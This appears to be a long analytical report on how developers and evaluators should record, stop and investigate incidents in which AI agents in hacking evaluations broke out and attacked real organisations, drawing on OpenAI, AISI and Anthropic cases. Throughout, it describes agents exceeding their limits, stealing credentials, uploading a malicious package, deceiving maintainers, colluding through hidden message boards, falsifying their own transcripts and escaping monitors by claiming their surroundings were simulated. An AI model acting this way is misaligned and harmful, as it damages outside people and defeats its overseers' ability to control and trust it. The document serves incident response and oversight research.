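| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity, and responders began stopping the runs | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack and blocked ExploitGym from running | 9 after |

The first sighting came nearly eight weeks before responders began to stop the runs on 19 July, and the June alert came 22 days before. Monitoring had therefore picked up the problem early, and much of the delay came from people's decisions. By the end of their June investigation, responders knew that agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the run continued. Scanning a network may have looked like normal work for a hacking test, but that is a guess. The alert log should record the reason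 for letting a run continue.

The June findings also seem not to have reached the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. According to OpenAI, they did not know about the message board when they dealt with the break-in on 5 and 6 July. Their repairs closed the route to administrator access and removed the shared credentials from new workloads, but on 8 July agents built another board out of folder names. If the July incident file had included the June alert, the leaders could have seen that they also had to keep agents from communicating.

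The alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, activity that OpenAI says played no part in the earlier intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's report mentions no alert triggered by the attack on Hugging Face. The first confidential data left Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, eight days and seven hours before the alert that eventually led OpenAI to discover the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

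Responders began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert at 12:03 on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a host machine and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Monitors and stop controls therefore need to be as separate from the agents as the event log is. The record should also give the times of the alert, the first look by a person, the decision to stop and the end of the last run, so that a reviewer can see which step took longest.

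### Discovery at AISI and Anthropic

| Case | Earliest action | Discovery | Delay | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about other activity |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | An alert from general security monitoring |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 24 July | About three to four months for the earliest | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
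| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Six to eight months | A search for transcripts to give METR |

AISI responded much faster than OpenAI once it had an alert. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. AISI had only 122 runs to deal with, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

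AISI was also somewhat lucky to get an alert, because it had no monitor on the evaluation itself. Its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, which the agent was using to get around restrictions on GitHub. If the agent had used only an ordinary connection, there might have been no alert. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run.

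None of Anthropic's incidents came to light through an alert during the run. Anthropic did monitor some high-risk evaluations live, but in general it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works badly for rare events. If reviewers check a randomly chosen share *q* of all runs, the chance that their sample includes at least one of *k* bad runs is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. A 10% sample would have had about a 52% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewers would need to check about 35% of all runs to raise that chance to 95%, and they would still have to recognise the problem. The record should therefore state what share of runs each monitor covered and how evaluators chose those runs, because a general statement that evaluations were monitored could be true even if only 1% of runs were checked.

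Anthropic reported in July that it stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, because some transcripts suggested that Claude might have reached the internet. It did not identify the three incidents until the next day. OpenAI's staff had stronger evidence on 27 June but let the run continue.

### Keeping dismissed alerts

People can dismiss an alert because they think it is false, or because they think it is true but tolerable. Responders dismissed the 27 June alert for the second reason, since they had confirmed what the agents were doing. Anthropic reports that automated monitors in its training environments flagged tasks that rewarded cheating or did not work properly, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

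Evaluators can find wrongly dismissed alerts only if they keep all the dismissed ones. When one dismissal turns out to be wrong, they can search for others made for the same reason. They also need the dismissed alerts to calculate how often a monitor raises false alarms, because an archive of only confirmed incidents would contain none.

Each entry should identify the run and give the evidence the reviewer saw, the decision, the reason for it and the name of the person who made it. A decision to continue should expire after a day or when a second alert arrives, so that someone has to look again. An expired decision from 27 June would have given responders on 5 July a reason to reopen the earlier case.

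The log also needs to record what people notice. An internal team saw the message board in late May, but OpenAI's report does not explain whom the team told or what anyone decided. That was the earliest chance to deal with the board, and a reviewer who had only the automated alerts would not know about it.

### Why each run ended

At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on OpenAI's message board stopped at the same time. They included JAN183411, the agent that had first run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and then helped to coordinate the attack. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed the agents, because two batches with different start times ended together and no agent on the board had mentioned budgets running out. They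 did not examine the ends of those transcripts to confirm this, and OpenAI's table of events has no entry for the stop.

It matters why the runs ended, because activity on the board had already dropped sharply before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. If a person at OpenAI ended those runs because of the agents' behaviour, somebody there knew about a problem a week before the alert of 19 July. If a routine process or a fault ended them, the attack was interrupted by chance, and a similar group of agents might go further next time. Neither report gives evidence of a deliberate stop. The sudden end also makes the agents' success harder to judge, because many probably had no chance to submit the cheating solutions they were working on.

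The recorded reason for ending a run can be correct and still omit the most important fact. The January run at Anthropic ended when the agent, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, used up its token budget. The agent had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. Anthropic reports that the agent recognised the problem and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this. The agent tried to give up seven more times. It reached the internet and broke into other people's systems only after the first failed attempt to abort. If the harness had carried out that first request, the run would presumably have ended without an incident.

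"Token limit reached" would be an accurate but misleading termination reason for this run, because a reviewer who read nothing else would think the agent attacked until its budget ran out. The record should therefore include every request to stop, whether it came from the agent, a monitor or a person, and how the harness handled it. A failed request should trigger an alert.

In the final entry, evaluators can choose from a short list of causes: the agent submitted an answer, the agent gave up, the run reached a limit, a monitor ended it, a person ended it, or something broke. The entry should also name the limit, monitor, person or fault. The list has to include "unknown", because staff who don't know the cause will otherwise probably pick the most ordinary one. If many runs end within a few minutes of one another for an unknown reason, someone should investigate before launching more.

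### Which monitors would have caught Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. The cyber classifiers are filters that block hacking in its products. In auto mode, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code, a classifier checks each proposed action and can refuse it. The offline monitor is a language model, with a second filter behind it, that reads transcripts afterwards, mainly to look for serious sabotage. The table shows the share of turns or actions that each monitor flagged or would have blocked.

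| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor without the agent's reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Apparently nothing |

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. The offline monitor accepted this and treated the attack as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the prompts, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Mythos 5 may not have intended to deceive the monitor, since a monitor that reads an agent's account of its situation can accept the agent's mistake as fact.

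It seems better to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alert if either run flags a problem. This would take more compute and produce more false alarms, but it would have caught both incidents. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would be a mistake. The monitor caught the research model only because that model's reasoning identified the harm the model had caused. Anthropic suggests the harm may have been hard to recognise from the commands and their results alone. The record should state which version of the transcript each run used.

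The cyber classifiers did well in this test, but evaluators could not have used them because they would have stopped every hacking test at the start. They raised flags within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack, and a single flag is enough to end a session. Auto mode was instructed to allow intended capture-the-flag activity, which may be why it missed most of the research model's attack, since the run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. A monitor for hacking tests needs a description of what is in scope. Anthropic now expects its partners to provide one and to end any run that violates the scope.

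Blocking an action does not stop the run. In limited re-runs where auto mode blocked an action, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone, but Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. After three blocks in a row, auto mode prompts the user for instructions. An unattended evaluation has no user to respond, so someone has to decide beforehand how many blocked attempts should end the run.

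Anthropic also has new live monitors that detect attempts to escape a sandbox, and it found that they catch these behaviours reliably. It built them after the incidents, so this result is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of incident. A fair test would also include many harmless runs, because a monitor that flagged everything would also have caught all three incidents.

### A stopping rule that people can apply

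"Stop if the agent behaves dangerously" is useless as a rule in a hacking test, where the agent's task is to attack something. A usable rule names an event that a machine can record, the action that follows, and the person who decides what happens next. For an evaluation without internet access, it could read:

> If the network log shows a completed connection from the test environment to an address not on the approved list, the harness pauses the run and pages the on-call engineer. Unless the engineer shows within 30 minutes that the log entry was wrong, all runs in that environment stop. They restart only after someone outside the evaluation team confirms the route is closed.

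In OpenAI's case, agents reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, just over three days before the first data left Hugging Face. The rule would have applied then, if the log covered connections the package server made on the agents' behalf. It would also have applied to each of Anthropic's incidents as soon as the agent connected to an outside system. It would not have helped AISI, which had allowed internet access. For AISI, the event could have been the first time an agent opened an account or uploaded something to an outside site.

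The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's new procedure. Monitors now check agents' reasoning and actions in training and evaluation runs, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff now have to justify continuing, whereas in June the evaluation kept running because nobody concluded that it had to stop. Under the new procedure, responders would have had to pause that evaluation because they had confirmed that the alert was real.

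OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may well be true, but responders had already received an alert two weeks before the breach, so the new rule about pausing is probably the more important change. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

The procedure still lets an agent continue while people investigate. On 19 July, agents took full control of a host machine at 15:59 and had created an administrator account by 16:48. Anthropic's new classifier for its internal evaluations blocks the action and ends the task, then alerts a person. Pausing the run immediately would be a good compromise, because staff could resume it after a false alarm and investigators could examine the machine as the agent left it. The pause has to freeze the machine and its network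 connections as well as the model, since an agent may have left programs running.

The rule should also make stopping easier than restarting. OpenAI reports that on-call staff "advised" on 27 June that the run did not have to stop, so it is unclear who had the final say. OpenAI is now defining who can pause an evaluation and who can approve restarting it. Anyone on call should be able to stop a run without permission, because a mistaken stop usually loses a few hours. A restart should need approval from someone who is not waiting for the results. The evaluations resumed on 7 July with a repaired server, but nobody had dealt with the agents' tendency to use it to communicate.

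### The cost of false alarms

How often an alert is right depends on how rare real violations are. Let *p* be the share of runs with a real violation, *s* the share of those runs that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged runs with a real violation is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A hypothetical monitor that flags 95% of violations and 1% of harmless runs would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one if violations occurred once in 10,000 runs, the upper end of Irregular's estimate. Fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. In AISI's evaluation, where agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs, about 89% of its alerts would be correct. Staff who have seen a hundred false alarms in a row will tend to dismiss the next alert, which is another reason to require a written explanation for each dismissal.

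Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what each one interrupts. If staff need half an hour to clear each alert, 100 false alarms take up 50 hours. Pausing only the flagged run loses very little of the evaluation's 100,000 hours of agent work (10,000 runs of ten hours each). If every alarm halts the whole evaluation, the 50 hours could use up all the time Irregular typically has to deliver its results. The sample rule therefore pauses one run first and stops the others only if nobody can clear the alert. Catching one intrusion into a real company also seems worth 50 hours of staff time.

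Tying a stopping rule to a measurable event should reduce false alarms, since checking an address against a list requires less judgement than deciding what an agent intended. Evaluators can also run a monitor on old, harmless transcripts before the test and record how many it flags.

Counting stopped runs as failures makes the model look less capable than it is, as counting refusals does. But leaving them out may discard the attempts of the most resourceful agents. Evaluators should report how many runs a monitor or a person stopped, and give the score with and without those runs.

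## Effects outside the boundary, and the search for unnoticed ones

An outside effect is any effect a run has on a system, person or dataset beyond the intended boundary. Stopping the run does not undo effects that have already happened, so evaluators have to record each one, tell the people affected, and find out whether other runs had effects that nobody noticed.

### What to write down for each effect

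| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Affected party | Everyone whose system, account, data or time the agent used, including the customers of a company it entered |
| Action | What the agent did, and whether it worked, failed or had an unknown result |
| Time window | The first and last moment, and how long anything harmful stayed available |
| Data | What the agent read, copied, changed and deleted, listed separately |
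| Things left behind | Accounts, files, messages, running programs and copies of data |
| Reversibility | What somebody has already undone, what they still can undo, and what they cannot |
| Evidence | Whether it comes from the transcript, network logs, the affected party or a platform such as GitHub |
| Notification | Who told the affected party, when, and what they sent |
| Uncertainty | What nobody has established yet, and who could establish it |

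Evaluators can easily leave affected parties out of the record. In the July attack on Hugging Face, some of the affected data belonged to its users. OpenAI reports that one agent read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. If the record named only Hugging Face, it might not occur to anyone to tell the owner of the private dataset that part of it had become public.

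The data field lists data the agent read separately from data it changed, because the affected party has to respond differently to each. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials from a real company and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company can replace a stolen password at any time, but it may need a backup to restore deleted records, and many companies keep backups for only a few weeks or months.

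The record should also cover failed attempts, in more detail than "attack failed", partly because some of them turn out to have worked a little. In AISI's most serious case, the maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI credits a suspicious member of the public with opening it only inside a secure, isolated environment. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, shows that the agent briefly had access to that person's environment. It also lists emails to both of the project's maintainers under invented identities, and five file transfers.

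The record should describe effects before anyone decides whether they amount to harm. In August, AISI wrote that its investigation had not identified any real-world harm, though some actions had a limited real-world effect. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that "no real-world harm was caused", which is a stronger claim than having found none. On the same day, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) described the actions as having "impacted real people and organizations". These statements are compatible, because an action can affect people without harming them, but the maintainers who had to deal with the fake reviewers may have their own view of whether they were harmed.

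### The package upload, field by field

The run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI is a good test of these fields because Anthropic has described it at length. The model took 1,881 actions. It reached the internet at about action 30 and had decided to upload the package by action 69, but it needed an email address to open a PyPI account and spent most of the run trying to get one. It published the package between actions 1,395 and 1,450, so roughly three quarters of the run had passed before any outsider could install its code.

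The middle column below combines Anthropic's July and September accounts. The right-hand column lists what Anthropic left blank in July and serves as the uncertainty field. Anthropic has since published the transcript, which may fill some of these gaps.

| Field | What Anthropic reported | Left blank in July |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | PyPI; the owners of 15 systems that ran the package; one security company whose credentials the model used | The names of the owners |
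| Action | Published three versions of the package, took the company's credentials and entered its live database | What the code did on the other 14 systems |
| Failed attempts | Tried to use payment-processor credentials and find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number | Who owned the payment credentials |
| Time window | Online for about an hour | The date of the upload |
| Data | Credentials copied, database accessed | Which records the model read, and whether it changed any |
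| Things left behind | An email account, a PyPI account and a collection point for stolen credentials | Whether anyone had closed them |
| Reversibility | PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically | Whether the company had replaced its credentials |
| Evidence | The transcript | Whether the company's own logs agree with it |
| Notification | Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations it counted as affected on 27 July, and had told PyPI by 30 July | Whether this company was the one it had not yet reached, and whether the other owners knew |

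The July announcement counted three affected organisations, one for each incident. It included only organisations whose systems a model had entered without permission, but the package also ran on systems with other owners. By September, Anthropic believed that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. That would make the incident much less serious than if the package had run on 15 programmers' laptops. However, this is an inference that the owners would have to confirm, and at least one vendor isolated its scanner so poorly that it leaked working credentials.

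The model did nothing to limit the exposure, which lasted only an hour because PyPI acted quickly. The run timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. A record of only the completed upload would not show that a longer time limit might have led to a second one.

The payment credentials are another reason to include failed attempts. If they belonged to a real business, that business needs to know they are exposed, even though the model got no money with them.

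### Why the affected party's records matter

A transcript contains what an agent tried and the results it received. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents installed a program on the company's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results, according to OpenAI. A result that no agent read may not appear in any transcript. Hugging Face's logs are a better source for what the program did there.

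The two companies' accounts cover different parts of the attack. Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 actions did not show whose agents had taken them. OpenAI describes fewer events but can identify the model responsible and its goal. It reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The owner of the machines is best placed to determine exactly how many the agents fully controlled.

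OpenAI can also explain actions that might have looked harmless in Hugging Face's logs. One agent used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, which could easily look like a download by the owner. Another took a private archive of test tasks, encrypted it, split it into five parts and posted them in a public dataset. Hugging Face's logs would show the upload, but it would be hard to find out what the parts contained without the agent's transcript.

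Some effects occurred on systems Hugging Face could not see. OpenAI found that from 9 to 13 July, agents had used a customer's account at a storage company, which it calls Organization 1, to hold credentials and attack code. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and relayed traffic through it. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. The record needs separate entries for Modal and its customer, because the customer's application was compromised even though the platform was not.

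To combine two such accounts, the organisations can match the actions in the transcripts with those in the victim's log. If an action appears only in the victim's log, a transcript may be missing or the action may have come from a different attacker. If it appears only in the transcripts, it may never have reached the victim, or the victim's logging may have missed it.

Platforms hold evidence that both sides may lack. AISI reports that when somebody on GitHub challenged the malicious code in its case, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A copy of the page made afterwards would have shown the edited version. Investigators need the edit history or the transcript to see what the agent first wrote.

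### How many runs, and of which model

Readers can conclude little from AISI's headline figure of 19 unsanctioned actions without knowing how many runs there were and which models took part. These figures combine AISI's counts with Anthropic's statement that nine of the runs with such actions were by Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
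| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall rate of 8% doesn't describe either model that misbehaved well, because it mostly reflects how many runs AISI gave each model. It would have been higher if AISI had tested only Mythos 5.

With so few runs, the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol could in principle be chance. Suppose that both models were equally likely to misbehave, and that ten of their 78 runs went wrong. The chance that at least nine of the ten would be Mythos 5 runs is

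[C(43, 9) × C(35, 1) + C(43, 10)] / C(78, 10) ≈ 1.7%

where C again counts the ways to choose runs. The difference is therefore probably real. But the calculation treats the runs as independent and otherwise alike, and they were not entirely. Some prompts were faulty, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub. A run-by-run list with the model, the prompt and the start time would let a reviewer take these differences into account.

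The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but this is weak evidence that they are safer. If the 44 runs were split equally among them, each had about nine. A model that took unsanctioned actions as often as Mythos 5 would have about a one-in-eight chance of taking none in nine runs.

Runs are also a better unit than actions for measuring how often agents misbehave. AISI explains that its 19 cases came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent and were not separate incidents. Its count is also not comparable with Hugging Face's total of over 17,000. AISI counted distinct kinds of step, such as an attempt to deceive a maintainer, while Hugging Face presumably included individual commands. Each record therefore has to define what it counts as an action.

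A very large denominator can be misleading too. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from a single scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company. To find out how likely Opus 4.7 was to attack that company, a reviewer needs the number of times it ran that scenario with the network open, which Anthropic did not give in July. The rate would be one in ten if there were 40 such runs, but one in a thousand if there were 4,000.

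### Telling the people affected

Evaluators mostly acted quickly once they knew whom to tell. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and began contacting the organisations the following Monday, although it was still trying to reach one when it published three days later. By 9 September it had notified all affected parties, including those in the January incident. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. GitHub then helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with.

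OpenAI's experience is a good argument for telling people about an incident before the investigation is complete, because doing so sped up its own investigation. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 20 July only so that exposed credentials could be replaced, but the exchange also helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the attackers.

A useful notice gives the affected party enough detail to search its own systems: the times in UTC, the addresses and account names the agent used, any exposed credentials, and what the agent appears to have read or changed. Anthropic gave PyPI technical indicators of this kind. The notice should also include a request to stop deleting logs. Anthropic did not notify the organisations affected in January until at least six months later, and many companies would have deleted their logs by then.

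Evaluators should copy whatever an agent has left on outside systems before having it removed. OpenAI describes a controlled process for preserving and then removing the public files at Organization 1. Deleting them immediately would have destroyed the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two investigations, but leaving them in place would have been worse, because other people or later agents could have used them.

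Even a minor effect can cause serious trouble if the affected party hears about it late. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026) report that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time or draw suspicion to an innocent person, and only the police could check whether this one had.

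### What a search for unnoticed cases has to state

When evaluators find one incident, they have to check whether there were others, usually by searching old transcripts. A report that they found no more is only as reliable as that search, so the accompanying statement should cover the points in this table, which compares Anthropic's search in July with the wider one it reported in September.

| What to state | July search | Wider search |
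|---|---|---|
| Population: which runs it covered | 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have had internet access | About 481 million transcripts, from the Frontier Red Team, many non-cyber evaluations, training environments, sub-agents and other sources |
| Method: how it looked for cases | An AI agent's search of the transcripts | A scan for signs of internet access, then a review by Claude of the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged |
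| Exclusions: what it left out | By mistake, a set of runs that also had internet access | Some non-cyber evaluations, since it covered "many" of them |
| Result, with the severity it applies to | Three incidents | The four known incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |
| Miss rate: how many real cases it probably overlooked | None given | It found all four incidents already known |

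The July search missed the January incident because the incident was not in the 141,006 runs searched. Evaluators should therefore record why they excluded any run from a search.

The wider search could fail at three points. Let *a* be the share of real incidents whose transcripts are in the population, *r*₁ the share of those that the first scan flags, and *r*₂ the share of flagged incidents that the second review recognises. The search then finds

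*a* × *r*₁ × *r*₂

of all incidents. If each share is 95%, the search finds about 86% of the incidents and misses one in seven. The first scan looked for signs such as public internet addresses and passed on only 1.9% of the transcripts, so most of the risk may lie there. The second review needs testing as well, because one of Anthropic's own monitors had accepted Mythos 5's statements that its surroundings were simulated.

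Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search would find unnoticed ones. A search that catches 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so this search could be missing half of all incidents. The searchers also knew about these four beforehand and may have designed the search with them in mind.

Checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts would not help much either. About 472 million were left after the first scan. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and found nothing, the rule of three would put the share of bad transcripts at no more than about 0.03%. That still allows for roughly 140,000 bad transcripts, and the known incidents involved only seven runs.

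A better method is to plant test cases. Evaluators can write or simulate transcripts of 300 realistic incidents, mix them into the transcripts being searched without telling the people who run the search, and count how many the search finds. If it finds all 300, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 1% of incidents like these. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of incidents that the evaluators didn't think to plant.

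Two independent searches can also provide an estimate. If one finds *n*₁ incidents, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, the total number is roughly

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one search finds 20 incidents and another finds 15, with 10 in common. Together they have found 25 of an estimated 30, so about five are probably still missing. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same incidents, as two searches by the same model might.

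### Where else to look

The search should cover much more than the evaluation that caused the first alarm. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that agents in an unrelated research workload had used six exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, more than six weeks before the main attack in July. The agents had created a repository on the site and built a small web relay there. OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected, and a search limited to ExploitGym runs would have missed the earlier one. AISI had already reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and is also auditing its past evaluations.

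If a search finds no outside effects, the record also has to state which environments the search covered. In August, Anthropic reported on a search of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out to reach something forbidden in evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools. Models had used several misconfigurations, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. These findings don't cover evaluations in a partner's environment, where all four of Anthropic's known incidents took place.

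The severity threshold matters just as much. A month after Anthropic reported no other cases of similar or worse severity, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several milder ones. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and describes their real-world impact as minimal. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

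The September statement was consistent with all of these cases, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that Claude had done nothing else to outsiders. A search statement should therefore give the number of milder cases found, or say that the search did not cover them. It should also say whether the search covered staff's everyday use of the model, since some unintended actions happen there and not in a test.

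Meta and Google have confirmed similar intrusions, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). The number of known victims is a poor basis for ranking developers, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts will probably find more victims than a company that searches a few thousand, even if its models behave better. To compare developers, a reader needs to know how many runs each one searched, how many of those runs could reach the internet, and how many cases the search probably missed.

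## How outside reviewers work from the record

A list of outside effects shows the damage an agent did, but not why it acted that way or whether it would do so again. *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published by METR on 28 July 2026, covers the questions outside investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. (A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.) According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants developers to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth.

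### The questions METR wants answered

The table summarizes METR's questions, as The Decoder and Wijk and colleagues describe them. For each question, it also lists the main evidence a reviewer would need and whether the investigation at OpenAI covered it.

| Question | Main evidence needed | Covered at OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions? | The configuration of each run | Yes |
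| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Transcripts with the raw chain of thought | Yes |
| Did they deceive anyone or work together? | Transcripts and messages | Yes |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | The model, and an environment to run it in | No |
| Was the behaviour part of a broader pattern? | Transcripts from other runs | No |
| How did training produce it? | Training data and earlier checkpoints | No |
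| Would the developer's fixes work? | The fixes, and a model to test them on | No |

METR asks that reviewers be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environment, and interview staff. To look for causes, reviewers would use a language model to search the training data and count similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to find out how it influenced the behaviour.

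METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI's investigation was one of these narrower ones.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation began the next day. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

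- which models took part, and whether any were not meant for release
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, in order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour

OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark, and the others have close counterparts in METR's post. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the benchmark contributed, because an impossible task drives an agent to look for ways to cheat. This answer is well supported, but the benchmark question is the only one on the list that is directly about causes, and it concerns the test rather than the model. A reader could easily conclude that a better benchmark would have solved the problem, although the investigators had no chance to examine the model's training.

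The reviewers spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset, and the model behind most of the attack was unavailable. OpenAI gave them free use of its other models, worth about $400,000, and raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At first OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with the analysis, so OpenAI supplied a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. Anyone who uses a model to read records of hacking will probably need the same exemption, and arranging it beforehand would save time.

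| Visit | New evidence | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts in two batches, and a full copy of the message board late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | Answers about how OpenAI had assembled the data | How agents reasoned about ethics, and that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | A nearly complete set of transcripts | How the large group projects developed, and that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

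OpenAI originally planned only the first visit. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but said they could continue without it if their report explained the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it because assembling the data would have taken substantial extra time. It reversed that decision after the investigators warned in their second draft that most of the attack might be missing, and OpenAI's own check gave a similar result.

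OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back twice. But if it had kept a complete list of runs with their transcripts, the investigators could have started with the evidence they didn't receive until their fifth day. They might then have had time for questions they had to leave open, such as what agents did when they finally had to submit an answer.

### When AI agents read the transcripts

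The investigators could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Even at one million tokens each, reading 1,300 of them would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. They therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, in roughly three steps:

1. Sol read every part of every transcript in search of one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
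2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, looked up their context and wrote a report.
3. The investigators read reports and checked selected passages by hand.

The investigators ran twelve of these searches over the full set. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several of the searches.

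Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands, and a later search specifically for them still missed some, including those of the agent that had founded the main message board. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human team could have covered the material in six days.

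The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summarised the malicious code change that an agent had described as network diagnostics, without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent look at the episode, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

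GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected one. They worried that reading about agents colluding might make Sol more inclined to collude. Sol may have written the lenient summaries without lying or colluding, since a model can pick up the viewpoint of a text without meaning to protect anyone. Either way, the report's anecdotes may make the agents' deception look milder than it was. The investigators suspect that Sol also exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, so the bias does not always favour OpenAI.

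Reviewers could reduce this risk by having a model from another developer repeat part of the analysis. A company may refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor's servers, but it could run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines. People should also read a random sample of passages before they see the model's verdicts, because a persuasive summary can influence the person checking it.

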